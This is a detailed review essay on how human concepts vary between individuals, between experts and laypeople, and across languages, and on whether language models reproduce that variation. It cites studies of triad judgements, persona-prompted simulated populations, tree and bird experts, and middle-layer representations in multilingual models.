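Studies of colour, kinship, triads and morality mostly compare one country or language with another, but people who share a country and a language can also differ in their concepts. For example, when participants judged the same THINGS triplets twice, their answers matched their own earlier choices much better than other people's.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count conceptual variants, which are measurably different versions of a concept among people who use the same word for it.

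### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Half judged ten common animals, and the other half judged ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each person was given one animal or politician as a target and chose which of two others was more like it. For example, someone given the finch might choose between a whale and a penguin. The nine others in each set form 36 pairs, and everyone saw each pair twice. About 90 people judged each target.

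People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so few of them can have been guessing. As with THINGS, memory may explain some of this consistency.

Two people with exactly the same concept will sometimes answer differently, because no one is perfectly consistent. At 88% consistency, they should disagree on about four of the 36 questions. Marti and colleagues therefore needed a way to decide when two people differ too much for inconsistency to explain it.

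### Sorting people into variants

The study used a clustering model called a Chinese restaurant process, named after customers choosing which table to join. The computer starts with everyone in one cluster, then removes people one at a time and reassigns each to a cluster. The chance that a person joins a given cluster depends on the cluster's size multiplied by how probable that person's answers are, given its members' answers. A new, empty cluster counts as having one member.

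Suppose one cluster has 60 people and another has 5, and a woman's answers are 100 times as probable in the small cluster as in the large one. The odds that she joins the small cluster are then 5 × 100 to 60 × 1, or about 8 to 1. The computer goes through all participants hundreds of times, and nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

Marti and colleagues say that the model is biased toward few clusters, but the bias is fairly mild. With their settings and 90 people, the formula gives an expected number of about five clusters before any answers are included. The answers can easily override this number. If nearly everyone gave the same 36 answers, hardly anyone would fit better in a new cluster, and the result would be a single cluster.

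A more serious limitation is that the model always sorts people into separate groups. Suppose that people differ only in how much weight they give to an animal's habitat, and that this weight varies continuously from none to a great deal. The model could still divide this range into several clusters. The number of variants therefore measures how much people differ, but the variants may have no sharp borders.

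### Estimating how many variants the sample missed

A sample of 90 people will probably miss some rare variants. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch animals in a forest and want to know how many species live there. If many species turn up only once in the catch, there are probably others that they have not caught at all. Marti and colleagues borrowed one of the ecologists' formulas. In its basic form, the estimated total is

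S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of variants in the sample, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of variants that only one person holds, and f₂ is the number that exactly two people hold.

Suppose researchers find 8 variants among 100 people, and 4 of these variants are held by one person each and 2 by two people each. The estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12, so the sample has probably missed about four. The version that Marti and colleagues used also counts variants with three or four holders, which can raise the estimate but never lower it.

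The estimate depends heavily on the four variants that only one person held. If one of those four people had clicked at random, removing them would lower the estimate from 12 to about 9. Marti and colleagues excluded nobody, and someone who clicks at random will usually end up alone in a cluster. The high consistency suggests that few people clicked at random, but even a few could change the estimate.

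### How many variants they found

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked about features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Each of the 1,000 judged 105 adjectives for two animals or two politicians, again answering every question twice. The two answers matched 86% of the time.

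| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants in the sample, from similarity | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Variants in the sample, from features | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant, from similarity | 14–70% | 13–33% |

The ranges run from the least varied word to the most varied. The ecologists' formula gave higher totals, of up to 50 variants in the first experiment and 66 in the second.

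The last row of the table is the most useful, because a large number of variants matters little if nearly everyone holds the same one. In the example with 8 variants, suppose 60 people hold the most common variant and 32 hold the second most common. Two people picked at random then share a variant 46% of the time, and the six rare variants hardly affect this figure.

The features show what some of the disagreements are about. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and that Trump is rich, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ in what they mean by "interesting" rather than in their concept of Trump.

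They also report that the two experiments agreed closely on which words have the most variants, with a cosine of 0.92 between the two lists of counts. This is weaker support than it seems, because the cosine of two lists of positive numbers can be high even when the lists are unrelated. For two unrelated lists that each have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.5, it would be about 0.89. The better evidence is that both experiments found several variants for every word, even though they used quite different tasks.

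### How often people agree

Marti and colleagues also report that two people gave the same answer 50% of the time on average, with a range from 33% to 62%. They conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But this figure can't be a simple count of matching answers. If a share p of people choose the penguin and the rest choose the whale, two people agree with probability

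p² + (1 − p)².

The chance that two people give the same answer to a two-choice question is lowest when people split evenly, at 50% (or about 49% with only 90 people). An average of 33% is therefore impossible, and an average of 50% would require an almost even split on every question, even on whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

The researchers don't explain in the main text how they calculated the 50% figure. They may have corrected it for chance, for example by setting an even split to 0 and full agreement to 100%. In that case, 50% would mean that people gave matching answers 75% of the time and differed on about nine of the 36 questions. That is still about twice as many as wavering would produce, so the evidence for real differences holds even if the figure was corrected this way.

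Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They tended to say about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. Their guesses rose only for answers that at least 80% of people shared.

Marti and colleagues see this as a strong bias towards believing that other people share one's concepts. However, a constant guess of two thirds could be about right on average. If a question splits people 80 to 20, the majority agree with 80% of people and the minority with 20%, so the average person agrees with 68%. The guesses show that people are bad at recognising when they are in a minority. But the 50% figure leaves unclear how often people really agree, so we can't tell whether they overestimate agreement in general. Marti and colleagues suggest that such unnoticed differences make political arguments harder to resolve, but they did not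 test this.

### Personal definitions

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine everyday things in their own words, including a plant, a jacket and chess. A language model turned each definition into a vector. The researchers then tried to predict which of two descriptions each person would find closer to their own idea of the thing. For a plant, the two might be a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot.

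Predictions from a person's own definition were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for predictions from somebody else's definition and 50% for guessing. Most of the gain over guessing therefore came from what the definitions had in common. Definitions of at most 150 characters leave out a great deal, so this test probably understates the differences between individuals. Some of those differences may be cultural, because the participants came from 18 countries and most were not native speakers of English.

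It is not clear why individuals differ. In a second paper with the same main title, Durstewitz (2026) used a large collection of word associations, in which people had typed the first three words that came to mind for each cue. For 10 of 25 social and economic words, including "ethnicity" and "education", people further apart in age had less similar associations. For 6 of 25 words about climate and nature, such as "hail", the same was true of people further apart in latitude. But the correlations were never much above 0.2, so a person's age or location is a weak predictor of their associations.

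### Simulating a population with a language model

Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. For research on concepts, this would work only if a model could simulate many people who differ as real people do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested ten open models with 7 billion parameters each.

They created simulated individuals either by raising the model's temperature or by using persona prompts, which told the model to be someone of a certain race, gender, home town, age and occupation. For comparison, they also put an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia before the question, either intact or with its words scrambled.

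In one task, the models chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each simulated person answered twice. In an earlier study, human participants had done the same with 88 colour chips. Murthy and colleagues measured how far apart a person's two choices were (d_own) and how far apart different people's choices were on average (d_others). The score for a word is the average over people of

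|d_own − d_others| / √2.

If a person's two choices are 10 units apart and choices by different people are 35 units apart, that person contributes (35 − 10)/√2, or about 17.7. The human average was 15.8, and every model scored lower.

Random answers can also produce a high score on this measure. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to choose between two colours that are 40 units apart. Each person's two choices are then either 0 or 40 apart, while different people's choices are 20 apart on average. Everyone contributes 20/√2, or 14.1, although they all choose by the same method. The human result is more convincing because each person's two choices were generally closer together than different people's choices, which coin tosses would not produce. The models' low scores probably mean that their colours varied little from one simulated person to the next. For "optimism" and other abstract words,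 people chose many colours and the models only a handful. "Skin" was an exception, for which people mostly chose light tones and some models chose a wider range.

The other task repeated the questions about animals and politicians, with up to 1,800 simulated people. Murthy and colleagues applied the same kind of clustering model and reported the probability that a population has more than one variant of a concept. This measure shows whether there is any structured variation, but it can't distinguish a population with two variants from one with 13.

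Most models again scored below people. The paper's abstract states that no model reached human diversity, but its results for this task include a few that did. People also varied more over politicians than over animals, and the models generally did not.

### Two different human baselines

Murthy and colleagues put the probability that a human population has more than one variant of a concept at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Marti and colleagues, whose data they cite, had earlier found a probability close to 1 for every word. Murthy and colleagues don't explain the difference.

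The two teams may have estimated the probability of a single cluster differently. Marti and colleagues rarely saw a result with only one cluster, so they estimated its probability from the average number of clusters and how much that number varied. Murthy and colleagues say they estimated it from the clustering model's output, but do not mention this step.

The baselines of 0.43 and 0.69 may instead be the chances that two people hold different variants. Marti and colleagues' figures put those chances at 30% to 86% for animals and 67% to 87% for politicians. Both baselines fall within these ranges, although the one for politicians is near the bottom of its range. The comparison between models and people is fair only if Murthy and colleagues calculated both in the same way. If they did not, it is hard to say how far short the models fell or whether any matched people.

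### Why random answers do not make individuals

Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more varied, but it does not make each simulated person consistent. Suppose half of a population compares animals by kind and half by habitat. When asked which of two animals is more like a penguin, the first half always picks the chicken over the seal and the robin over the whale, and the second half does the reverse. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives each answer a probability of 50%. But if it answers each question separately, the same simulated person may pick the chicken over the seal and then the whale over the robin.

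| Answers about the penguin | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| chicken, robin | 50% | 25% |
| seal, whale | 50% | 25% |
| chicken, whale | 0% | 25% |
| seal, robin | 0% | 25% |

The simulated people disagree exactly as often as the real ones on any one question. But over 36 questions, hardly any of the simulated people would follow either pattern, and the clustering model would tend to treat them all as one inconsistent group.

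Murthy and colleagues found something similar. Their simulated people agreed with each other no more often than real people did, by the same unclear measure of agreement, but showed little sign of separate variants. The researchers conclude that the variation was mostly not the structured kind found among humans.

A persona prompt could solve this problem in principle, because the same description comes before every question. If the mixture account of training text is right, the description should give more weight to what similar people wrote. But this helps only if the description predicts the person's concepts, and Durstewitz found weak correlations with age and latitude, which suggests that such facts predict little. A prompt that says "you compare animals by where they live" might work better than one that gives a home town and a job, though the researcher would then be supplying the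 variant of the concept. In Murthy and colleagues' tests, irrelevant and scrambled sentences increased diversity more than the personas did.

### Does post-training make models more uniform?

Murthy and colleagues grouped their models into five pairs, with one model in each pair having had more training on human or AI preferences between answers. The models with more of this training generally showed less diversity, but the effect was small. On the colour task, the difference was about 0.5 points on a scale where people score 15.8, so preference training probably explains little of the gap between models and people. On the similarity task, the extra training lowered the probability of more than one variant by about 8 percentage points.

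The comparison also leaves out most of post-training, because all but one of the models without preference training had already learned from example answers. The researchers excluded the exception, the original Llama 2, because it gave too many unusable answers in both tasks.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the missing comparison, though with ordinary text instead of concepts. Pretrained models wrote much more varied continuations of Reddit material than versions trained to follow instructions. A combined system, in which the instruction-trained model selected from candidate texts, kept nearly all of this variety. This suggests that pretrained models retain some of the differences between writers, but the variety could also come from the same random mixing as in the penguin example.

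Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) interpret the loss of diversity differently in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, suggesting that post-training mostly removes poor answers and merges the good ones. If a pretrained model answers a controversial question with "yes" in some attempts and "no" in others, the post-trained model may present both sides in one long answer every time. Its answers are then more alike, although each one covers more viewpoints.

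Lake and colleagues tested this with two sets of open-ended questions and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On the controversial questions, the average answer length rose from 37 words before post-training to 412 after, and the overlap in wording between repeated answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Most of the post-trained model's answers presented both sides, while the pretrained model's answers usually took one. Content that appeared only in the pretrained model's answers tended to be unhelpful. GPT-4 made most of these judgements, so they depend partly on what one post-trained model rates as helpful.

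This reading can't explain the results on animals, because a model that may answer only "whale" or "penguin" can't present both views. The model might have learned several variants and be able to describe them all if asked an open question, but Lake and colleagues did not test concepts. Merging also loses the proportions. If a model answers that some people compare penguins with birds and others with sea animals, a reader can't tell whether the split is 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

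### Close to the average, but unlike any one person

*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) used representational similarity analysis to compare models with individuals as well as with a group. Eight people had each given 2,211 ratings of how related 67 objects were to one another. The researchers asked several models to do the same, usually as 24 simulated people with names such as "Ms. Olson".

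GPT-4o's average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human average, while the median correlation between two people was only 0.50. These figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging removes personal quirks, which makes an average easier to match than an individual. If all eight people correlate at 0.50 with each other, a ninth person who is just as similar to each of them will correlate at about 0.67 with their average, which is somewhat lower than GPT-4o's correlation.

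Its simulated people were also much more alike than the real ones. Some models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, came closer to the human level of disagreement but matched the human average less well. No model combined a good match to the average with realistic differences between individuals. The study had only eight human raters, so it gives only a rough idea of how much people differ. The names may also have given the models very little information about whom to imitate.

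Durstewitz found a similar pattern in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. He asked it for three associations with each of 25 sensitive words, 20 times per word. For 22 of the words, the model's answers were on average closer to a given person's answers than other people's answers were. The main exception was "suicide", for which the model's answers were further away.

A model can be closer to people, on average, than they are to each other if its answers stay near the middle. If three people's answers lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, the average distance between two people is 6.7, but the average distance from a model at 5 to a person is only 3.3. Gemini's answers did vary less than people's, by a factor of about 3.4. Some of this difference is expected, because Durstewitz compared 20 answers from one model with answers from many people, and one person answering 20 times would probably also vary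 less than a crowd.

### Newer models and more detailed personas

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Murthy and colleagues' experiment on larger models. The review *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) reports that research on whether models capture differences between people is still at an early stage, with conflicting findings. Recent studies of related tasks mostly suggest that models still don't capture these differences well.

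*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave each model 1,144 personas and compared the resulting answers on personality and moral reasoning with those of 2,058 people. In most models, the simulated people clustered in a few groups near the human average, and unusual people were missing. Models scored between 0.06 and 0.80 on a measure of how much of the human range they covered, where people score 1.

Bhattacharyya (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that adding detail to the personas given to models made the simulated people more alike, though some combinations of traits worked better than others. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models could give typically human word associations or varied ones, depending on the temperature, but none matched the human balance between the two.

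Personas increase variety in some tasks. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the ideas of simulated groups fell into about 23 categories when the model had creative personas and 19 when it had none. Ordinary personas increased variety further. But producing many different ideas is easier than reproducing the particular ways people's concepts differ.

Researchers could also build a population from different models. *Machine individuality* (2026) found that each model rates words in its own consistent way, even after allowing for general habits such as giving high ratings. Random sampling lacks this consistency. However, the models' ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.48 to 0.67), and there is no particular reason why ten models should differ in the same ways as ten people.

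A better test would use the answers Marti and colleagues collected, which are online. Researchers could show a model half of one person's answers about the penguin and have it predict the rest. If it did better than a program that always predicts the majority's answer, it would have learned something about which answers tend to come from the same person. For example, if someone chose the seal over the chicken and the whale over the robin, the model should predict that they also chose the dolphin over the eagle.

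## Expert and lay concepts

Expertise from work can change how people group things as well as how much they know about them, and the change depends on the kind of expertise. A botanist groups the box elder with the maples because it is a maple. A park worker who has to keep cutting it back may know the tree just as well but group it with other nuisance trees.

### Three kinds of tree expert

In 1997 Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran published a study of 24 people in the Chicago area who worked with trees. Each person sorted cards with the names of 48 local trees into groups that "go together by nature", then merged the groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) summarises the results. Taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education, produced groups that matched the scientific classification almost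 exactly, with a correlation of 0.97. Landscapers also made groups based on use, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers tended to set aside "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. In total, the experts put the box elder among the weed trees 13 times and never put the sugar maple there. Despite these differences, botanical groups were the most common overall.

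Lynch and colleagues also asked 24 experts and 20 university students how good an example of a tree each of 48 species was. The table shows how five of the species ranked.

| Tree | Experts' rank | Students' rank |
|---|---|---|
| White oak | 1 | 5 |
| Sugar maple | 2 | 7 |
| Green ash | 10 | 36 |
| Tulip tree | 18 | 48 |
| Amur maple | 46 | 1 |

The experts' typicality ratings correlated with the students' at only 0.38, whereas ratings from the three kinds of expert correlated with each other at 0.75 to 0.81. Students gave high ratings to trees they knew. They also rated the Amur maple highly, although few had heard of it, probably because they recognised the word "maple". Experts gave tall trees higher ratings and weedy ones lower ratings. Height and weediness predicted the experts' ratings better than a tree's similarity to other trees did, although on the usual account of typicality the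 best example of a category is the one most like the rest.

The gap between students and experts partly reflects knowledge, since people can't judge trees they have never heard of. The differences among the experts are better evidence that work changes how people group things, because all of them knew the trees. The taxonomists sorted trees by botany but rated them by height and weediness, so a researcher who used only one of these tasks would miss part of their concept of a tree.

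### Students, birdwatchers and Itza' Maya

The Itza' Maya farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala, and many of them know its plants and animals very well. They differ from American students in this knowledge, but also in language, schooling, age and much else, so Medin, Atran and their colleagues added American experts as a third group. If the American experts resemble the Itza', knowledge probably explains why the Itza' differ from the students. If they resemble the students, culture or schooling is a more likely explanation.

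In a study described by Medin and Atran in *The Native Mind*, Itza', American birdwatchers and novices recruited on an American campus sorted pictures of birds. For birds from the Chicago area, the novices' sorting correlated with scientific classification at 0.38, the Itza's at 0.45 and the birdwatchers' at 0.60. The Itza' came closer than the novices despite not knowing these birds and having no training in Western science, while the novices had grown up with both. For Guatemalan birds, the figures were 0.34, 0.61 and 0.70. The researchers used a traditional classification based on both resemblance and descent, and one based on descent alone might have given different figures.

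The groups also reasoned differently. When asked which of two diseases was more likely to affect all birds, novices often chose the one found in more typical birds and gave that as their reason. Birdwatchers and Itza' talked about where the birds lived and how a disease might spread, and never gave typicality as a reason.

Medin and Atran call the novices the "odd group out", which fairly describes the novices' reasons but not all their choices. When a question offered a choice between a songbird and another kind of bird, novices chose the songbird 86% of the time, birdwatchers 66% and Itza' 40%, so the birdwatchers were closer to the novices than to the Itza'. For the Itza', the best examples of a bird are large, striking and good to eat, such as the ocellated turkey.

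*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar test with mammals. One question asked whether all mammals on an island were more likely to have a disease found in wolves and deer or one found in wolves and coyotes. Someone reasoning from similarity should choose the first, because a disease that affects two animals this different probably affects many others. The researchers gave tree experts the same kind of question about trees.

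| Group | Items | Chose the more varied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan students | mammals | 96% |
| Taxonomists | trees | 86% |
| Landscapers | trees | 71% |
| Itza' Maya | mammals | 35% |
| Maintenance workers | trees | 27% |

The maintenance workers answered much like the Itza', so a general difference between Americans and Maya cannot explain the results. The amount of knowledge cannot explain them either, because taxonomists know a lot about trees and answered more like students. Formal education may partly explain them, since maintenance workers generally had less of it than the other experts.

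The Itza' and the maintenance workers had good reasons for their answers. One Itza' woman thought a disease of rats and mice would spread further than one of tapirs and squirrels. She explained that rats and mice live close together, but that tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to carry the disease between them. Maintenance workers pointed out that birches catch diseases easily and that people plant them everywhere.

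The Itza' also used ecology when they sorted mammals, grouping monkeys with other climbing animals and setting the otter apart because it lives in water. The students sorted mostly by size and shape. Even among experts, sorting varies by culture. Medin and Atran report that Menominee fishermen in Wisconsin were much more likely to group fish by ecology than other expert fishermen in the area.

### Philosophers and "knowledge"

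Experts can also differ from everyone else over an abstract word, such as "know". In a Gettier case, someone has a good reason for a true belief but is right by luck. For example, a woman looks at a clock and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most philosophers would deny that she knows the time.

*Expert or Esoteric?* (Starmans and Friedman, 2020) compared the judgements of 204 philosophers with those of 1,581 academics in seven other disciplines and 336 laypeople. In some Gettier cases, laypeople and the other academics said that the person in the case had knowledge, but philosophers did not. Reminding participants that the person might be wrong made laypeople and the other academics much less willing to attribute knowledge, but had no effect on philosophers. The other academics were more sceptical overall than either philosophers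 or laypeople, so a stricter standard among philosophers does not by itself explain these differences.

*Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, a reply to the study, argues that philosophers share the ordinary concept of knowledge but understand it better than other people do. It notes that 52% of laypeople and 29% of other academics attributed knowledge to someone whose belief was false, while no philosophers did. Other research suggests that many people who say this don't mean it literally. When given the option, they prefer to say that the person "only thinks she knows". Some of the gap between philosophers and the other groups may therefore come from loose speech.

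The reply also concedes that laypeople may be right about some Gettier cases in which the evidence is genuine. Suppose a man believes there is a car in his garage because he parked his there, but a thief has since replaced it with another. A growing number of philosophers now accept that people can have knowledge in such cases.

### Leaving the definition to experts

When experts and laypeople group things differently, both may have the right concept. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think so. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and had much the same idea of both, but he still referred to elms when he said "elm", because other people in his community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour, in which ordinary speakers use a word and rely on experts to settle what it refers to. Both the lay idea of an elm and the botanist's definition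 therefore have some claim to be "the" concept.

*Explaining Expert Categorisation* describes a psychological theory by Medin and Andrew Ortony that contains a similar idea. According to this theory, people classify things by their surface properties, but their concepts also contain a placeholder for whatever makes a thing what it really is. The placeholder can include the belief that experts know what that is.

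Results from Coley and colleagues fit this theory. American students know more about trees and fish in general than about oaks and trout. But when the researchers told them that some members of a group had an unfamiliar enzyme or disease, they were much more willing to generalise to all trout than to all fish. They seemed to expect trout to have important things in common, though they could not say what. Coley and colleagues suggest that the name itself creates this expectation.

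People do not always defer to experts, though. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was a kind of fish oil, which merchants had to have inspected. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that whale oil was fish oil. Botanists don't settle what counts as a tree either, because trees evolved several times in separate branches of the plant kingdom. An online comment in *Acknowledge that all of our categories are weird and a little arbitrary* cites John Wentworth's observation that image-generating networks tend to learn this everyday category anyway. A small change inside such a network can add trees to its pictures or remove them.

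### What a model can learn about whales

A whale belongs with a shark by looks and habitat, but with a cow by descent. In the invented example below, w is the weight a person gives to descent, and the rest goes to looks and habitat.

| Pair | Likeness in looks and habitat | Likeness in descent | Overall, w = 0.2 | Overall, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale–shark | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| whale–cow | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

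The whale is grouped with the cow rather than the shark once w passes about 0.53. But a person with a w of 0.2 can still know from a teacher or a book that a whale is a mammal. A model may also give the expert's answer when asked directly but still group whales as most laypeople do. Correct answers about classification therefore don't show that a model's similarity structure matches an expert's.

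Training text supports both groupings. Encyclopedias and research papers describe whales as mammals. In sea stories, whales appear with sharks, ships and harpoons, and rarely with cows. If the mixture account of training text is right, a model's default grouping will depend on how much of its training text about whales comes from each kind of writing. The style of a prompt should also matter, because a word like "cetacean" is much more common in scientific writing than in stories.

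Models have learned a good deal of expert classification. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025), models classified vertebrates correctly 95.6% of the time, plants 95.1%, invertebrates 89.1% and fungi 87.5%. They were much less accurate about where species live, at 53.5% for vertebrates. The two tasks may not be equally hard, but birdwatchers and Itza' often reason from where animals live, so a model could know a taxonomist's categories without being able to reason as other experts do.

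General writing may also mention particular species less than it once did. Medin and Atran describe a study of quotations in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, in which use of the word "tree" fell by 26% between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while use of words for particular kinds, such as "oak" and "maple", fell by 50%. A model trained mainly on recent everyday writing would have relatively little exposure to tree experts' vocabulary.

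If a language model calls a whale a fish, that is not good evidence that it has learned a lay concept. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) reports that an early language model completed "Whales are" with "mammals" but "A whale is a" with "fish". The same model also called a horse a bird, which no group of people does, so it was probably unreliable rather than using an expert concept learned from one kind of text and a lay concept learned from another.

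Nearly everyone uses the word "know", so most training text should reflect the lay concept. But Gettier cases, such as the story of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock and so has a true belief by luck, are common in philosophy and rare elsewhere. A researcher who tests a model with one may therefore be prompting it to answer as a philosopher, even if it uses "know" as laypeople do in ordinary conversation.

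### Comparing models with both groups

The human data that researchers use to score models often favour lay concepts. The THINGS team, for example, dropped many objects because online workers gave them a broader name, such as "bird" for a blue jay. Birdwatchers would have said "blue jay", so this step removed some of the objects on which experts and laypeople are most likely to differ.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, counts an example as typical if it comes readily to mind. This measure is closer to the students' standard for trees, familiarity, than to the experts' preference for tall trees without weedy habits.

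*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested whether a prompt can make a model name things as an expert would. Most people who see a picture of a poodle call it a "dog", but psychologists have found that experts tend to use more specific names in their own field. The researchers showed 28,250 pictures to two fairly small models, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo (7 billion). The models described each picture in as few words as possible. In a second test, the models first had to name the kind of expert who would know about the object and claim to be one.

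With the expert prompt, the share of answers containing the everyday word fell from 60% to 54% for Llama and from 52% to 49% for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models shift as human experts do. The drop is consistent with this, but the researchers counted only whether the everyday word appeared. Replacing "dog" with "animal" or a wrong word would have lowered the share just as replacing it with "poodle" would. The expert prompt also used up part of the 30 tokens allowed for each answer, leaving less room for the everyday word.

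*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared AI judges with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Experts and models chose the better of two answers to questions about diet or mental health. The models agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. The models therefore often disagreed with experts, but this does not show that they judged as laypeople do. The study is also only indirect evidence about concepts, because two people can prefer different advice about a diet and still group foods in the same way.

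None of these studies had experts, laypeople and a model group the same things. Researchers could start with the 48 Chicago trees, because Lynch and colleagues published the experts' and students' rankings. They could ask a model to rate each tree first without further instructions, then as a taxonomist, a landscaper, a maintenance worker and someone who knows little about trees.

A model could correlate highly with the experts without matching them any better than it matches the students. The experts' and students' ratings correlate at 0.38, so a model that gave the average of the two would correlate at about 0.83 with both. The model's rating of the Amur maple would be more informative, because students ranked that tree first and experts ranked it almost last. Researchers would also need new ratings of other trees, in case the published ratings were in the model's training data.

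To test how a model groups animals, researchers could use triads in which looks and descent conflict, such as salmon, shark and cow. A salmon looks and lives more like a shark but is more closely related to a cow, and few people learn this at school. Whale, shark and cow would be a poor choice on its own, because so many people have learned that whales are mammals. A model that paired the whale with the cow but the salmon with the shark would probably have learned a well-known fact about whales without grouping animals by descent.

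## One conceptual scheme or several inside a model

Hindi speakers call a father's mother *dadi* and a mother's mother *nani*, while English speakers call both women "grandmother". A model that writes in both languages might have a separate set of concepts for each, or one set that it expresses in different words. Researchers often can't tell which from its answers alone, so they have also examined the activity inside models.

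### Three hypotheses

Under the averaging hypothesis, a model has a single conceptual scheme, blended from all its training text and expressed in whatever language the prompt uses. If most of that text is in English, the scheme will be largely English. The model would judge the two grandmothers to be as similar in Hindi as in English.

Under the switching hypothesis, a model has several schemes, and a cue such as the language of the prompt selects one of them. Given a prompt in Hindi or English, the model would group relatives as speakers of that language do. If researchers altered the representation of grandmothers that it uses in English, its judgements in Hindi would stay the same.

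Under the adjustment hypothesis, all languages share one space of concepts, but cultural cues shift some of them. A Hindi prompt would move the concepts of maternal and paternal grandmother somewhat apart and leave most other concepts where they were. A change made to a concept in English would carry over into Hindi.

The mixture account of training text predicts that a cue will change a model's answers, which counts against pure averaging. It doesn't favour switching over adjustment, because it concerns what a model answers, not how the model arrives at the answer.

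### Describing a scheme and using it

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o answered "orange" when they asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. By contrast, Japanese people who speak English as a second language often answer "green" in English, but "orange" if the question is about America.

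GPT-4o could describe what is typical in Japan but didn't use that knowledge when language was its only cue. People can also describe concepts they don't use. An anthropologist may explain that speakers of a language with an Omaha kinship system call a certain small boy "uncle", and still think of him as a cousin.

A model could describe Hindi kinship correctly under any of the three hypotheses, because any scheme can include facts about other people's concepts. To distinguish the hypotheses, researchers need tasks in which the model groups things itself, without being asked how somebody else would. The two abilities can differ a good deal. In the survey experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was better at predicting people's answers than at giving similar answers itself.

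### English-like states in the middle layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. The model uses the vector from the last layer to choose the next token. Researchers use a method called the logit lens to apply that final step to an earlier layer and see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used this method on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. In one task, the model had to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. Across such prompts, the lens found no sensible word in the first 40 of the largest version's 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70 it mostly found the English word, here "flower", and the Chinese word became dominant only in the last ten layers.

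Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They do not conclude that it translates everything into English first. Most of each middle-layer vector pointed in directions that have little to do with choosing the next token, so the lens could not decode that part.

Their method could not show whether these concepts differ between languages. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, then translated them into German, French and Russian. This choice makes the results easy to read but leaves out most words whose meanings really differ. The lens would also be a poor test of such words, because the nearest English word to both *dadi* and *nani* would probably be "grandmother" even if a model represented them as quite different people.

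Wu, Yu and colleagues extended the finding to ordinary sentences and other models in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024). They compared the internal states for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations, in Llama 2, Llama 3, the Chinese model Baichuan 2 and the multilingual BLOOM. In all four, a sentence was closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

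The bias towards English depended on the training text. When Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, processed English sentences, the lens showed mainly Chinese in its middle layers. In BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, no language clearly dominated. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports this with models trained on different mixtures of languages. These models developed internal mechanisms shared across languages even when the mixture had no English or no dominant language.

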